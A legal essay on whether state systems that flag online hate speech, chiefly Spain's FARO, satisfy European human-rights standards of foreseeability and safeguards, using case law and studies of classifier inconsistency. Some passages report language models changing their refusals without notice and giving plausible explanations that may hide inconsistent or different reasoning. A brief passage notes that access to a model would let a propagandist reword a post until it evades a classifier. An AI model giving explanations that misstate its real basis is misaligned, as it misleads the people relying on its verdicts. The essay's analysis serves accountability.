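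None of this matters much while OBERAXE only counts such posts, since the count has no direct consequences for their authors. It would matter if platforms started limiting the visibility of "polarising" posts to improve their HODIO scores, because people would then lose readers over a category that no law defines. OBERAXE already records cases in which platforms limit the visibility of reported posts without removing them, for example by no longer recommending them.

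### How strictly the Court applies the standard

The Strasbourg Court was also generous to the state in *Delfi AS v Estonia* (2015), as it had been in *Sunday Times*. The Grand Chamber accepted that a news site could have foreseen its liability for readers' comments under general rules of civil law, partly because it was a professional publisher that could take legal advice. Two judges dissented.

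The Court also sometimes avoids deciding whether a law is foreseeable. In *Dink v Turkey* (2010), a year before Akçam's case, it had doubts about "Turkishness" but held that it did not need to decide whether the law was too broad (Strasbourg Observers, 2011). The seven judges who first heard the Hungarian case also skipped foreseeability and found a violation because the fine served no legitimate aim. Applicants who win on another ground have little reason to complain, but legislators do not learn whether the wording of their law was acceptable.

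The assumption that people can take legal advice also favours states. A national newspaper has lawyers, but someone replying to a minister's post is unlikely to consult one first. The case law allows for this, because the precision a law needs depends partly on how many people it addresses and who they are. A law about posts that anyone in Spain might write should therefore be clearer than a law for newspaper editors.

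Laws on speech need general terms because nobody can list every sentence that incites violence. A keyword rule would be perfectly predictable, but it would flag lawful posts and miss vicious ones. Words such as "incite" and "insult" are vague because people have to apply them in context. The Strasbourg Court holds that national courts exist partly to resolve the doubts that remain.

Court rulings can make a vaguely worded criminal offence foreseeable, because courts publish their reasons and lawyers can read them. English judges had been writing about contempt for generations before the *Sunday Times* asked for legal advice. This argument is much weaker for FARO's labels. A supervisor checks a label and a platform decides what to do about the post, usually without any judge considering whether the label was right, so the categories can stay as vague as they were at first. OBERAXE could make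 them clearer by publishing anonymised examples of posts it reported and posts it decided not to report, with its reasons.

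## Whether a classifier's decisions can be foreseeable

One argument is that even if the Spanish parliament wrote all of FARO's categories into a clear statute, the system's decisions would still be unforeseeable, because a program would sort the posts and their authors would have no way to look up how it does so.

### The argument from opacity

The argument is that interference resulting from a state flagging system is not prescribed by law, because people must be able to foresee, to a reasonable degree, the consequences of what they write, and under such a system they cannot. The consequences depend on a model and its threshold rather than on the words of the statute, and the model and threshold are neither public nor stable.

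Murphy (2017), in *Algorithmic surveillance*, made a version of this argument about intelligence agencies, starting from *Weber and Saravia v Germany* (2006). German intelligence officers had searched international telecommunications for catchwords. The Strasbourg Court rejected the complaint, partly because the law required each monitoring order to list the catchwords, and an independent commission supervised them. Murphy points out that simple catchwords such as "bomb" or "rocket" are easy to understand, but a program that keeps revising its own criteria can become opaque even to its designers. Murphy called this opacity a "perhaps unconquerable" obstacle to foreseeability.

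Secret surveillance has to meet only a looser standard of foreseeability, so the argument that a classifier's decisions are unforeseeable should be stronger against requests to remove posts. The European Court of Human Rights does not seem to have decided a case about a text classifier. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled on self-learning software, but in the context of screening air passengers.

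People must be able to foresee the consequences of their speech, but foreseeability is a matter of degree, so an occasional unexpected classification would not make a whole system unlawful. The requirement also applies only when there is a consequence to foresee, and a monthly count of posts that identifies no one has no consequence for the people who wrote them.

### How much depends on the software

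The model is the real criterion for FARO's monthly totals, because the software alone assigns nearly all the labels. It is only partly the criterion for removal requests, because OBERAXE's staff read each post before reporting it. The software can keep a post out of the monthly sample the staff work from, but it cannot by itself cause a post to be reported.

The sample probably adds more uncertainty than the software does, because it is so small that most people whose posts FARO classed as hate speech in 2025 would never have had one reported. The law normally tolerates this kind of uncertainty. A speed limit is foreseeable even though drivers cannot predict which speeding cars the police will stop.

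A speed camera, though, measures speed, which is what the law limits. A classifier measures something else, such as how closely a post resembles earlier examples, and its operators hope that the result matches the legal category. If the match were perfect, anyone who understood the law could predict the label, and the model's secrecy would hardly matter. How much secrecy matters therefore depends on how often the label depends on something other than the legal rule, which experiments can measure.

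### Equally accurate models that disagree

The clearest evidence comes from work on predictive multiplicity, where models with about the same overall accuracy classify the same item differently. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained one toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data. They changed only the random seed, a number that sets the starting values of the model's final layer and the order of the training examples. They discarded five versions that performed too far below a reference model and ran the other 35 on four collections of toxic and harmless text.

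On 34.2 per cent of the texts, at least two of the 35 models disagreed. Gomez and colleagues trained a different classifier 20 times and kept 16 versions, for which the figure was 23.9 per cent. Among these 16, racist texts drew conflicting verdicts more than twice as often as sexist ones.

The 34 per cent figure includes every text that at least one of the 35 models classified differently from the others, so it would tend to rise if the researchers trained more models. An author is more likely to care about the chance that two particular models disagree, say this month's and next month's. That chance was 8.3 per cent for the first classifier and 6.9 per cent for the second. On average, a disputed text split the 35 models about 30 to 5.

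The material was also difficult. Some of the collections were designed to defeat classifiers, and the reference model classified only 58 per cent of one of them correctly. Ordinary posts and today's larger models would probably produce fewer conflicts. But the models also gave conflicting results on some texts on which every human annotator had agreed, so borderline cases do not fully explain the conflicts.

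Gomez and colleagues compare such a model to a judge who flips a coin. They argue that its randomness, however small the percentage, violates the requirement in the UN's main treaty on civil and political rights that the law provide for any restriction on expression. This seems too strict for the Convention, which requires reasonable predictability. The comparison is also slightly inaccurate, because a trained classifier of this kind gives the same text the same score every time. Chance only affects which version of the model the developer ends up with. A closer comparison is a judge who is chosen by lot and then hears every case in the country.

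Still, the experiment supports an important part of the argument from opacity. When two of these models disagree, no reading of a statute could explain why, because the models differ only in their random seed.

### What happens when the supplier changes

A ministry also chooses which company's system to use. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems: moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, four general-purpose language models, and Google's Perspective, which scores comments for toxicity. They used templates to build more than 1.3 million English sentences. Each sentence combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a hateful, neutral or positive phrase. Some of the hateful sentences also included a call to act against the group.

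The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 on Perspective to 0.943 on Mistral's service. For identical sentences about "woke people", OpenAI's service averaged 0.417 and Mistral's averaged 0.943. Scores for some positive sentences also differed widely. Praise of "alt-right members" scored 0.957 on Mistral's service and zero on GPT-4o.

Scores from different systems are not strictly comparable, because 0.5 may mean different things on different scales. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the results that OpenAI's service flagged text that scored about 0.40 or higher, while Mistral's threshold was about 0.63. Neither company had clearly documented its threshold. A ministry that switched from one service to the other could change which political insults it collects without anyone amending a rule.

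This study has a weakness as evidence against a state system, however. Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the language models no definition of hate speech, to see what each model would treat as hateful by default. A ministry applying a statute would presumably include the statutory definition in its instructions to the model.

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave newer models a written policy of up to about 3,000 words and asked them to label 4,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network. Two of the models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, mostly agreed with each other. On posts that Bluesky had already labelled, their agreement was 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, and it was higher on the other posts. When the researchers varied how much of the policy they supplied, 95 to 96 per cent of each model's verdicts stayed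 the same.

This is the best evidence against the argument from opacity, because it suggests that different models can converge when given the same detailed rules. But adding detailed rules also roughly halved the share of random posts that the models flagged. Both results can be true because most posts are harmless. If the share of flagged posts falls from 10 per cent to 5, 95 per cent of the verdicts can stay the same while half of the flags disappear. People who write borderline posts may therefore get much less stable verdicts than the headline figure suggests.

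The remaining disagreements were mostly about judgement. One model often called a post "rude" when the other called it safe. When two of the researchers reviewed the disputed posts, their agreement on which model had decided better was only 0.27. Six of Bluesky's nine labels concern sexual or graphic content or self-harm, whereas OBERAXE's "discriminatory narratives" seem closer to "rude", so the overall agreement rate may overstate the consistency of a system like FARO. Majumdar and colleagues also did not have expert moderators judge the political posts.

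A written definition does not always control the result either. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) gave four current models 421 sentence patterns, each completed with seven groups, including women, Muslims and immigrants. All four models scored above 95 per cent on a standard accuracy measure. Yet changing only the group changed the least consistent model's verdict on 10.5 per cent of the hateful patterns, and the most consistent model's verdict on 0.9 per cent.

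Two of the models missed hateful sentences about women much more often than otherwise identical sentences about other groups. Wang and Song then added a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic, but the gap remained. The definition did not list immigrants, and one model stopped treating some attacks on them as hateful. Careful drafting therefore affects a model's decisions, but not always as the drafter intended.

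The study's test labels "Allowing any more immigrants into government will ruin our country" as hateful, but one of the models classified it as political commentary. A court applying Article 10 might well reach the same conclusion as the model. Neither reading is absurd, and an author in Spain cannot know which one the ministry's software would apply.

Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026), in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, attribute such differences between models to "censorship-as-deployed" rather than to safety training alone. If they are right, a ministry that rents a model also adopts some of its supplier's views about what people should be allowed to say.

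### A criterion that keeps changing

FARO's criteria also change while the system is running, through what OBERAXE describes as "continuous" adjustments to the monitor. Adding a keyword brings in posts that earlier searches missed. Adding a profile to those being watched means the system can collect one person's post but not an identical post by someone else. Changing the internal rules can give an old phrase a new label.

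Training the software on reviewed posts is the least predictable of these changes. Someone chose the new keyword and could explain why, but retraining can shift the scores of posts unrelated to the new examples, possibly without anyone at the ministry noticing. Scores shifted in this way when Gomez and colleagues changed only the random seed.

OBERAXE makes these changes to improve accuracy, and they may well do so. A classifier that learns new racist slang matches its intended category more closely, so its results are easier to predict for someone who knows the definition. Instability therefore doesn't always harm foreseeability, but it becomes a problem when nobody can tell whether a post's label changed because the software improved or because it drifted.

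A ministry that rents its model may not know when the model has changed. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide how much to invest in start-ups. He put identical questions to nominally the same dated version of GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and again a year later. The model still favoured founders from elite universities, but the effect had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. Three other models from 2025 could no longer be retested in the same way. Suppliers' notice periods ranged from none to six months.

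These were investment decisions, and hate-speech labels may be more stable or less. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) covers material closer to political speech. The researchers repeatedly asked models to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 social issues and recorded the refusals. In August 2025 GPT-4.1 began refusing much more text about Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion. Neither change was announced. Refusing to repeat a text is different from labelling it hateful, but a ministry's labels could change unannounced in the same way.

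Older scoring tools have the same problem. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, cites work in which Perspective's scores changed enough over time to alter the ranking of models that researchers were comparing with it. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that compliance documents may therefore describe a model other than the one in use. OBERAXE's note on FARO dates from March 2025, so it cannot reflect any later adjustment.

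### Whether detection has to be foreseeable at all

Much of the argument fails if foreseeability applies only to the legal rule and not to the tool used to find possible breaches. The police may use a sniffer dog even though nobody can explain exactly how it recognises cocaine. People can foresee that possessing cocaine is a crime, and the court convicts them for possessing it, not for the dog's reaction.

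This reply is right about a system that only flags posts for a person, who then applies a clear law. KIVI, the German media authorities' tool, comes fairly close, since its reviewers are supposed to discard lawful posts. *Weber and Saravia* does not contradict this, because the Strasbourg Court valued supervision of the catchwords but did not require the government to disclose them to callers.

The reply fails when the label has consequences of its own. A person searched because of a police dog's mistake has still been searched, even if the police find nothing. Similarly, if a ministry stores a "dehumanises" label under an author's name and other officials can look it up, the label affects the author before anybody applies the law, and even if nobody ever does.

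The reply also works only where there is an underlying legal rule. OBERAXE's wider layer contains posts that it considers lawful, so there is no offence for the software to detect. The only standard for these posts is the category and how the software applies it.

### Human officers and human reviewers

Defenders of these systems can also point out that human decisions are opaque. An officer who decides that a post "incites hostility" may be tired or prejudiced, and cannot fully explain the decision either. The researchers who judged the disputed Bluesky posts agreed only weakly with each other, which also suggests that human judgments are hard to predict. A classifier even has an advantage, because its operators can test it on 10,000 posts overnight, which they could not do with an officer.

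But an officer can answer questions in court and follow a ruling that the office's interpretation was wrong, whereas someone has to change a model's instruction or training and then check that the change worked. One officer's mistaken idea about sarcasm might also affect only a few hundred posts, while a model applies the same mistake to every post it scores. Comparing classifiers with people therefore helps a government most when it has tested its model thoroughly and can still reproduce the model's verdicts.

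Human review is the most important safeguard, and it undoes much of the harm from wrong flags. If an officer reads every flagged post, applies the statute and deletes the label when the post is lawful, what happens to the author depends on the statute rather than the classifier. Ideally, the officer should decide before seeing the label, because knowing that the software labeled a post hate speech may influence the decision in a doubtful case.

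The safeguard is weaker in FARO, where no person sees most of the labels and staff sometimes apply a platform's rules instead of the law.

Another problem with reviewing only flagged posts is that reviewers never see what the software missed. Suppose the software flags an unlawful post about Muslims but misses an equally unlawful one about women from Morocco. An officer reports the first, and the platform removes it. Its author could have foreseen the removal, so a complaint about foreseeability would be weak. The author's complaint would instead be about unequal treatment, and it would be much more serious if the software consistently missed posts that favoured the government.

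### Publication and evasion

Governments also object that publishing the criteria would help people evade them. That is a good reason to keep search terms secret, and the list of watched profiles too, because people on it could post from another account.

The risk of evasion is a much weaker reason to withhold a language model's written instruction than to withhold a list of keywords, because most of the instruction describes meanings, which are harder to disguise than words. The ministry could publish the instruction but withhold any examples of coded language.

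Whether to publish an exact threshold is a harder question. An author who knows only that the threshold is 0.8 can't predict whether a post will reach it. But a determined propagandist who also had unlimited access to the model could rewrite a post until it scored 0.79. A ministry could reasonably give the threshold and full access to a court and to approved researchers, and publish how the system treats a large set of example posts.

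### Three designs under one statute

A hypothetical statute can illustrate how much the technology matters. It lets a ministry ask platforms to remove posts that dehumanise people because of their national origin. To find such posts, the ministry could use a published keyword list, a model it has frozen and had audited, or a language model that its supplier updates continuously. Someone then writes the invented post about the minister and the parasites, which is lawful under this statute.

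| | Published keyword list | Frozen and audited model | Continuously updated language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the author predict the flag? | Yes, by checking the list | Roughly, from published tests on similar posts | Roughly, from the statute, but the answer may change |
| Likely result for the invented post | Flagged, because "migrants" and "parasites" are close together | Depends on the model, but the same in March and June | Probably not flagged, though an update could change this |
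| Can a court reproduce the result a year later? | Yes, with the dated list | Yes, if the ministry has kept the model and its settings | Often not, because the old version may be gone |
| How does it change? | Officials edit the list | Officials replace the model after a new audit | The supplier changes it, sometimes without notice |
| Main weakness | Ignores context and is easy to evade | Falls behind new slang | Nobody can be sure that earlier tests still apply |

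The keyword list is the most predictable design and arguably the worst. The writer of the invented post could have known it would be flagged, but the flag has little to do with the statute. Foreseeability under the Convention concerns how the law will be applied, so a predictable misreading of the law does not satisfy it. If an officer reads every flag, the list does little harm to people who post and mainly wastes the officer's time. If the labels go straight into a database that identifies people by name, the writer has a good complaint, even though they could have checked the list before posting.

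The continuously updated model may apply the statute best on any given day. It would be acceptable where an officer reviews every flag, the ministry deletes the flags the officer rejects, and nothing else depends on the label. If a label has lasting consequences, the frozen model is the better choice, because an author can challenge the system that produced the label. The ministry could still replace the frozen model two or three times a year to keep up with new slang, as long as it tested each version and announced the date of the change.

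Freezing a model is practical only if the ministry, or a contractor bound by its instructions, runs the model. According to Facchini, such models avoid the problem of audits that expire when a supplier makes a change. Using one need not reduce quality much, since Gemma 4, which anyone can download and run, came close to the best commercial model in the Bluesky experiment.

### What records, tests and explanations would add

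Publishing the statute's definitions, the instruction to the model and a good set of decided examples would best help authors predict a label. Publishing the rest of the system would help them less, because few people could predict a label by reading FARO's 100,000 semantic rules, and nobody could by reading a language model's internal weights. Researchers could, however, use the weights to run tests and tell the public what they found.

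A ministry could go further and let people test a draft before they post it. This would be the most direct way to make the classifier's decisions foreseeable, but many people would hate showing a political post to a ministry first. A tool that ran on the author's own phone could keep the draft private, but it would also let people reword a threat until it passed.

Facchini recommends recording the model version with every response. The study's 2025 test had not logged which version the supplier served, so a year later nobody could establish what had caused the change. A ministry would also need to keep the threshold, search terms, rules and list of watched profiles as they stood when it labelled a post. OBERAXE already uses an application called ALERTODIO to record the posts it reports and what platforms do with them, and could add these details there.

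Such records let a court find out afterwards why a post got its label, but they do not help the person posting predict that label. They also cannot reveal predictive multiplicity, because a record of one model does not show whether an equally accurate model would have decided differently.

A ministry could test how predictable its classifier's decisions are by training ten versions with different random seeds and publishing how often they disagree. Where they disagree about a post, it could store a label only if an officer confirms it. It could also repeat Wang and Song's test with groups that matter in Spain, and with the names of political parties, to see whether the same insult gets the same label. SCL's *Algorithmic Surveillance* (2016) raises the idea of reviewers with technical, legal and ethical training. Such reviewers could do this work.

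Asking a second company's model to confirm each flag would be cheaper but less reliable. In Wang and Song's study, all four models made the same mistake 9.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Many of these shared errors arose because the models applied a broader definition of hate speech than the test did. Such errors are the worst kind for a ministry, because the second model would confirm the first model's flag on lawful speech.

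Tests show how the classifier handles types of posts, but they cannot guarantee the result for a particular post. They also go out of date when the model changes, so the ministry would have to repeat them after every significant change, not just once a year.

Explanations are the most tempting remedy because a language model can easily write one for every post, but a single explanation can hide inconsistent decisions. Wang and Song collected such explanations and found that when the least consistent model failed to flag a hateful sentence about women, it often described the sentence as personal dislike, while it described the same sentence about another group as an attack on a protected group. The researchers could use the explanations as evidence of a double standard only because they had both to compare. An author who receives one of them sees a plausible reason and no sign of the inconsistency.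 The explanation also may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

Generated reasons can still help an officer find the relevant words in a long post. But a court needs to know why the ministry acted, which only the ministry can explain. The officer who sends a notice should therefore write down which legal category the post falls into and why, in terms the post's author could dispute without knowing anything about the software.

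## What limits on official discretion the law must contain

No law requires OBERAXE to log its model versions or record its reasons, so even if it started doing both, it could stop at any time. Under the Convention, the law itself must limit officials' discretion.

### Searches without suspicion

In 2003 London police stopped and searched Kevin Gillan, who was on his way to protest at an arms fair, and Pennie Quinton, a journalist who had come to film the protest. The Terrorism Act 2000 let officers search anybody in an authorised area for items connected with terrorism, whether or not they suspected anything, and the authorised area covered all of London. In *Gillan and Quinton v United Kingdom* (2010) the Strasbourg Court found that the searches were not in accordance with the law, because an officer could choose whom to search on a hunch. It was not enough that the searches were foreseeable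 in the sense that anyone who read the Act could learn that the police might search them.

In 2015 the UK Supreme Court upheld a different power, which also let police search people without suspecting them individually, in this case for knives and other weapons. But as the High Court later explained in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026), a judgment on facial recognition, the police could use the power only in a defined area and for a limited time. They also needed evidence that it was necessary, had to record their grounds in writing, and had to explain each search to the person searched.

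English judges now ask whether the scope of a power is in practice "dependent on the will of those who apply it". A broad power can pass this test if rules govern how officials use it.

Officials who run a state flagging system have discretion over the search terms, the accounts to follow, the threshold for flagging a post, and which posts to read and report. A statute that limited only the reporting would still let them decide whose posts the software collects.

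### Telephone tapping in Russia

The Strasbourg Court has set out its most detailed list of safeguards in cases on secret interception. The applicant in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) was a magazine editor who ran the St Petersburg branch of a press freedom group. He challenged Russian rules that required mobile phone companies to install equipment giving the security service direct access to calls. As in the Swedish interception case, the Grand Chamber accepted the complaint without proof that anyone had listened to the applicant's calls.

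According to the Court, a law on interception must set out:

- the offences that can justify it;
- the categories of people whose calls the authorities may intercept;
- a time limit;
- the procedure for examining, using and storing the material;
- the precautions for passing it to others;
- the circumstances in which officials must erase it.

The Court also looks at who authorises the interception, who supervises it, whether the people affected ever find out, and what they can do about it.

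Russian law had several of these safeguards on paper, including a judge's warrant. But it allowed interception for offences as minor as pickpocketing, and of people who might have information about an offence. Russian judges usually did not check whether there was a reasonable suspicion. The security service could also skip the warrant, because it did not have to show one to the phone company. The rules prohibited the equipment from logging interceptions, so the prosecutors who supervised the system had no reliable way to discover unlawful ones. All seventeen judges found a violation of Article 8.

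When OBERAXE flags a post as an ordinary user, the platform has no record that a ministry was involved. The only record is in OBERAXE's own application, ALERTODIO. A statute should therefore make that record compulsory and give an outside body access to it.

### Britain's bulk interception

Zakharov's case was mainly about tapping particular people. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v United Kingdom* (2021), the Grand Chamber considered a system that collected communications in bulk and then searched them, which is closer to what FARO does. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, intercepted traffic on internet cables and searched it using "selectors", such as an email address.

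The European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state may conduct mass surveillance, but reasoned that the intrusion grows as the material is collected, searched, examined by an analyst, and then stored or passed to another agency. The law therefore has to provide what the judgment's headnote calls "end-to-end safeguards". Neerhut and Hutson explain in *European Court of Human Rights holds that mass surveillance is not fundamentally incompatible with human rights law* that the Court added two requirements to its older list. The law must now also define how an independent body supervises compliance and how an independent body reviews it afterwards.

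British law failed in three respects. A minister authorised the interception, rather than someone independent of the government. The application for a warrant did not state the categories of selectors that analysts would use. Nobody had to approve a selector linked to a particular person before an analyst used it. The Court wanted someone to check the categories of selectors and any selectors aimed at individuals, but it did not ask for a list of every selector, because analysts used too many and changed them too often.

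The British system also violated Article 10 because it did not sufficiently protect journalists' sources, as Voorhoof (2021) explains in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom*. The Court required a judge or another independent body to approve in advance any search terms that analysts knew were connected to a journalist.

### Which safeguards apply to public posts

These cases concern private conversations, while FARO reads what people have chosen to publish. The Strasbourg Court accepted a similar distinction in *Uzun v Germany*, where it did not apply the full interception standards to the GPS tracking of a suspect's movements in public, because tracking usually discloses less about a person's "conduct, opinions or feelings". A government would object on this basis to applying those standards to FARO, but the Court's reasoning gives little support to a system that searches for political posts,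 because it collects people's opinions.

*Glukhin v Russia* is a better guide, because the police found the protester on a public channel and in a public place. The Court still looked for limits on when, why and against whom the authorities could use facial recognition, and for rules on authorisation, storage, supervision and remedies. Russian law had none of these, and the Court strongly doubted that it met the legality requirement. The Court did not rule on the point because it found the interference unnecessary in any case. So most of the list seems to apply in public too, though probably less strictly.

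Approval by a judge is the hardest safeguard to transfer. It would be excessive for a search of public posts containing a racist slur, where a senior official's recorded approval should be enough. But a profile on FARO's watch list is much like a selector linked to an individual. Someone other than the person who proposes adding the profile should approve the addition, record the reason and set an end date. If the profile belongs to a journalist, a candidate or a party, the approval should come from outside the ministry.

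The case for notifying people is stronger for public posts than for intercepted calls. The Grand Chamber did not require Britain to notify people of interception, partly because anyone who suspected it could complain to a special tribunal without evidence. Spain has no equivalent tribunal for FARO. Telling an author that the ministry reported a post also reveals very little about the ministry's methods, and the notice can wait if prosecutors are investigating.

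### Facial recognition in Cardiff and London

The English facial-recognition cases show how detailed judges expect the law to be when surveillance is open and in public. South Wales Police used cameras in Cardiff to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Ed Bridges passed the cameras while shopping in December 2017 and while protesting at an arms fair in March 2018.

In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that the force's rules left too much to individual officers. The rules did not make clear who could be on the watchlist, which could include "other persons where intelligence is required", and they contained no criteria for where to put the cameras. The Council of Europe's summary adds that the force had not investigated whether the software was biased by race or gender. But the judges thought the interference would have been proportionate if it had been lawful. They also described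 the automatic and almost instant deletion of data on anyone who did not match the watchlist as a crucial safeguard.

The Metropolitan Police in London rewrote its facial recognition policy in September 2024, after Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo had brought a claim against it. Police cameras had mistaken Thompson, a youth worker, for his brother, and Carlo is the director of Big Brother Watch. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight* attributes the change to the claim, although the police had decided to review the policy two months before the pair sued. The police also paid Thompson a settlement over the old policy.

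The new policy allows the cameras in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing persons, at security operations for major events or critical infrastructure, and where specific intelligence places a wanted person. A crime hotspot is an area 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or its rise, is in the top quarter for the local command area. The policy lists who may go on each kind of watchlist. An officer must apply in writing, and an authorising officer must refuse any disproportionate deployment. The authorising officer must also consider whether the cameras might discourage people from protesting, and must treat places such as polling stations as sensitive.

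Thompson and Carlo argued that the police could still put cameras in almost any busy part of London. Their expert calculated that the hotspot rules made 85 per cent of the force's area eligible, and later revised this to 62 per cent. In April 2026 the High Court refused to admit this evidence and dismissed the claim. The two judges reasoned that a policy can cover a large area without allowing arbitrary decisions within it. Each deployment had to satisfy the rules on why, who and where together, and the guidance on proportionality gave officers practical instructions as well as a statement of the law. "Operational experience", one of the grounds for identifying a hotspot, meant the force's collective knowledge, not an officer's hunch.

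Both sides agreed that the legality test was the same under Articles 8, 10 and 11, so the policy passed it under all three. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) adds that the judges gave weight to the duty to consider chilling effects on protest.

The judges were right that breadth alone does not make a power arbitrary. But when many places are eligible, something has to guide officials' choice among them. In London, the bidding process and the proportionality assessment help guide it. OBERAXE has far more choice, because it reports so few of the posts FARO detects. Even if every detected post were eligible for reporting, an official could pick the ones that embarrassed the minister. A flagging statute therefore needs a rule for choosing among eligible posts, such as random sampling with a recorded exception for urgent threats.

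The London ruling helps governments by confirming that a published policy can supply the limits if officials already have a legal power to act. It is less helpful on how detailed that policy must be when officials monitor speech. The judges treated the cameras as a fairly mild intrusion because the police delete unmatched faces at once, have no interest in passers-by and are not trying to regulate anyone's conduct. FARO, by contrast, keeps records of what people wrote, and OBERAXE asks platforms to remove some posts.

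The treatment of thresholds in facial recognition is also hard to apply to monitoring posts. In 2019 the High Court decided in Bridges' case that the rules did not need to specify the software's sensitivity, and the Metropolitan Police has since raised its threshold from 0.6 to 0.64. A higher threshold for faces reduces mistaken stops without changing who counts as wanted, whereas a lower threshold for posts can bring in a different kind of speech. Someone should therefore have to approve and record that change.

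### What the London ruling left open

Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues stress that the judges decided only whether the policy's terms had the quality of law. They did not decide whether using the cameras was necessary, because the claimants had not raised it. The media law blog Inforrm lists three other gaps:

- The claimants' argument about discrimination was so brief that the judges could not accept it.
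- The police may have used the same watchlist in different places, which would suggest that they had not drawn it up for the location. The judges thought this concerned how the police applied the policy, not whether the policy was lawful.
- The judges declined to consider permanent cameras, calling the question speculative.

The last question became less speculative in June 2026, when *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* (Foot, 2026) reported that the police planned to install dozens of fixed cameras in central London by the end of the year. The government has promised a dedicated legal framework for facial recognition.

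Thompson said after the judgment that he intended to appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for the appeal. No appeal ruling seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the High Court's decision stands for now. It does not bind Spain or the Strasbourg Court.

### Passenger screening and self-learning software

None of these cases depended on software that changes its own criteria. The Court of Justice addressed such software in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a Belgian human rights group's challenge to the screening of air passengers. An EU directive requires airlines to give booking data to the authorities, which compare it with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria" for spotting possible terrorists and serious criminals.

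The Court held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weight of each one, without human intervention or review. It was also concerned that passengers might be unable to challenge a result in court if nobody could work out why the program had picked them out. The criteria must be specific and non-discriminatory, and must take account of circumstances that point towards innocence. Staff must check each match individually, using clear written standards, and the authorities may not make a decision that harms a passenger based only on the automated result. A court reviewing such a decision must be able to see the criteria and how the program works.

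This ruling does not ban machine learning in general. The word "pre-determined" comes from the passenger directive and does not appear in the GDPR's general rules on processing personal data. However, the concern about remedies comes from the EU Charter, which would also apply to FARO where OBERAXE acts within the scope of EU law. It probably does so when it processes personal data under the GDPR.

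How the ruling would apply depends on the system's design. FARO's semantic rules are pre-determined because people wrote them. It is less clear whether retraining a model on reviewed posts counts as human review of the criteria, because a person checks the posts but perhaps not how they change the model. A frozen model cannot change its criteria by itself, but its results are still hard to explain. When a supplier updates a language model, humans have intervened, but they work for the supplier and may know nothing about the ministry's legal duties. Someone at the ministry should therefore have to approve each update.

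### The Dutch welfare system

In 2020 a court in The Hague considered a challenge by human rights groups and a trade union to SyRI, a system that combined data from several public bodies to identify people who might be committing welfare, tax or labour fraud. The government did not disclose the risk model or its indicators, so the judges could not check its claim that the system was fairly simple. People whom SyRI flagged were not automatically told.

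The Council of Europe records that the law on SyRI violated Article 8 because it did not strike a fair balance. The case was therefore decided on necessity, and the Hague judges left open whether the law was accessible and foreseeable enough. But the law lacked transparency and a way to verify what the system did, and both safeguards also limit official discretion. The Dutch government did not appeal.

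SyRI used government records that people had little choice about providing, and it did not restrict anyone's speech, but judges would face much the same difficulty with a system that flags speech. A court cannot tell whether officials kept within their powers if the ministry describes its classifier only in general terms.

### German police databases

In February 2023 the German Constitutional Court ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police analyse data from separate databases. Hesse was using software from the American company Palantir. The court held that combining existing records is an intrusion in its own right, because the analysis can produce new information about people, including those who have done nothing to attract police attention.

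How strict the law must be depends on the kinds and amount of data and on the method of analysis. If a law allows broad use of data and open-ended methods, police may use the analysis only where there is a specific danger to something particularly important, such as a person's life. A legislature that wants to set a lower threshold for police use has to limit the data or the methods. It must put the essential rules in the statute itself, although published administrative rules can supply some details. Self-learning systems need special procedural protections because it is hard to trace how they reach their results.

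Both laws were too broad. The Hamburg provision became void immediately, and Hesse had until the end of September 2023 to amend its law, which it did that summer. Other states have passed similar laws. In July 2025 the Society for Civil Rights, a German campaign group, filed a complaint against Bavaria's law, and the Constitutional Court could use the case to decide how much detail such laws need.

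The ruling concerns police records and privacy, so it would not directly decide whether the media authorities may run KIVI, but its reasoning helps in judging how dangerous a system could become. FARO analyses public posts, which is not very intrusive, but it would be far more so if officials could match the labels with other government files. The ministry that runs FARO is also responsible for social security. Nothing in OBERAXE's published method suggests such matching, but a statute should prohibit it.

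### A checklist for a flagging statute

The table below adapts the safeguards from these cases to public posts and compares them with what OBERAXE and the German media authorities have published. No court has said that a law on flagging posts must contain all of these safeguards.

| Safeguard | What the statute should require | FARO | KIVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | A closed list with legal definitions | Defined in a note that OBERAXE can revise; includes lawful posts | Suspected breaches of media and criminal law |
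| Sources | Named types of source; recorded approval and an end date for each watched account | Public posts on five platforms; watched accounts undisclosed; approval procedure unknown | Websites and social networks; how staff choose and approve them is unknown |
| Retention | Immediate deletion of posts that do not match; fixed periods for the rest | Unknown | Unknown |
| Sharing | Named recipients and purposes | Platforms and a specialist prosecutor; other access unknown | Platforms and prosecutors; other access unknown |
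| Human review | A person applies the law before a label is stored under a name or leaves the ministry | Two people check each post in a monthly sample; software alone labels most posts | Staff examine each suspected breach before the authority acts |
| Notice | The author learns who asked for removal and why | None described | Normal in formal proceedings; unknown for removal requests |
| Complaint | An outside body can order deletion of the record and withdrawal of the request | No dedicated route described; general legal remedies remain | Courts can review formal decisions; unknown for removal requests |
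| Independent audit | Regular tests with published error rates | No error rates published; any outside audit is unknown | Unknown |

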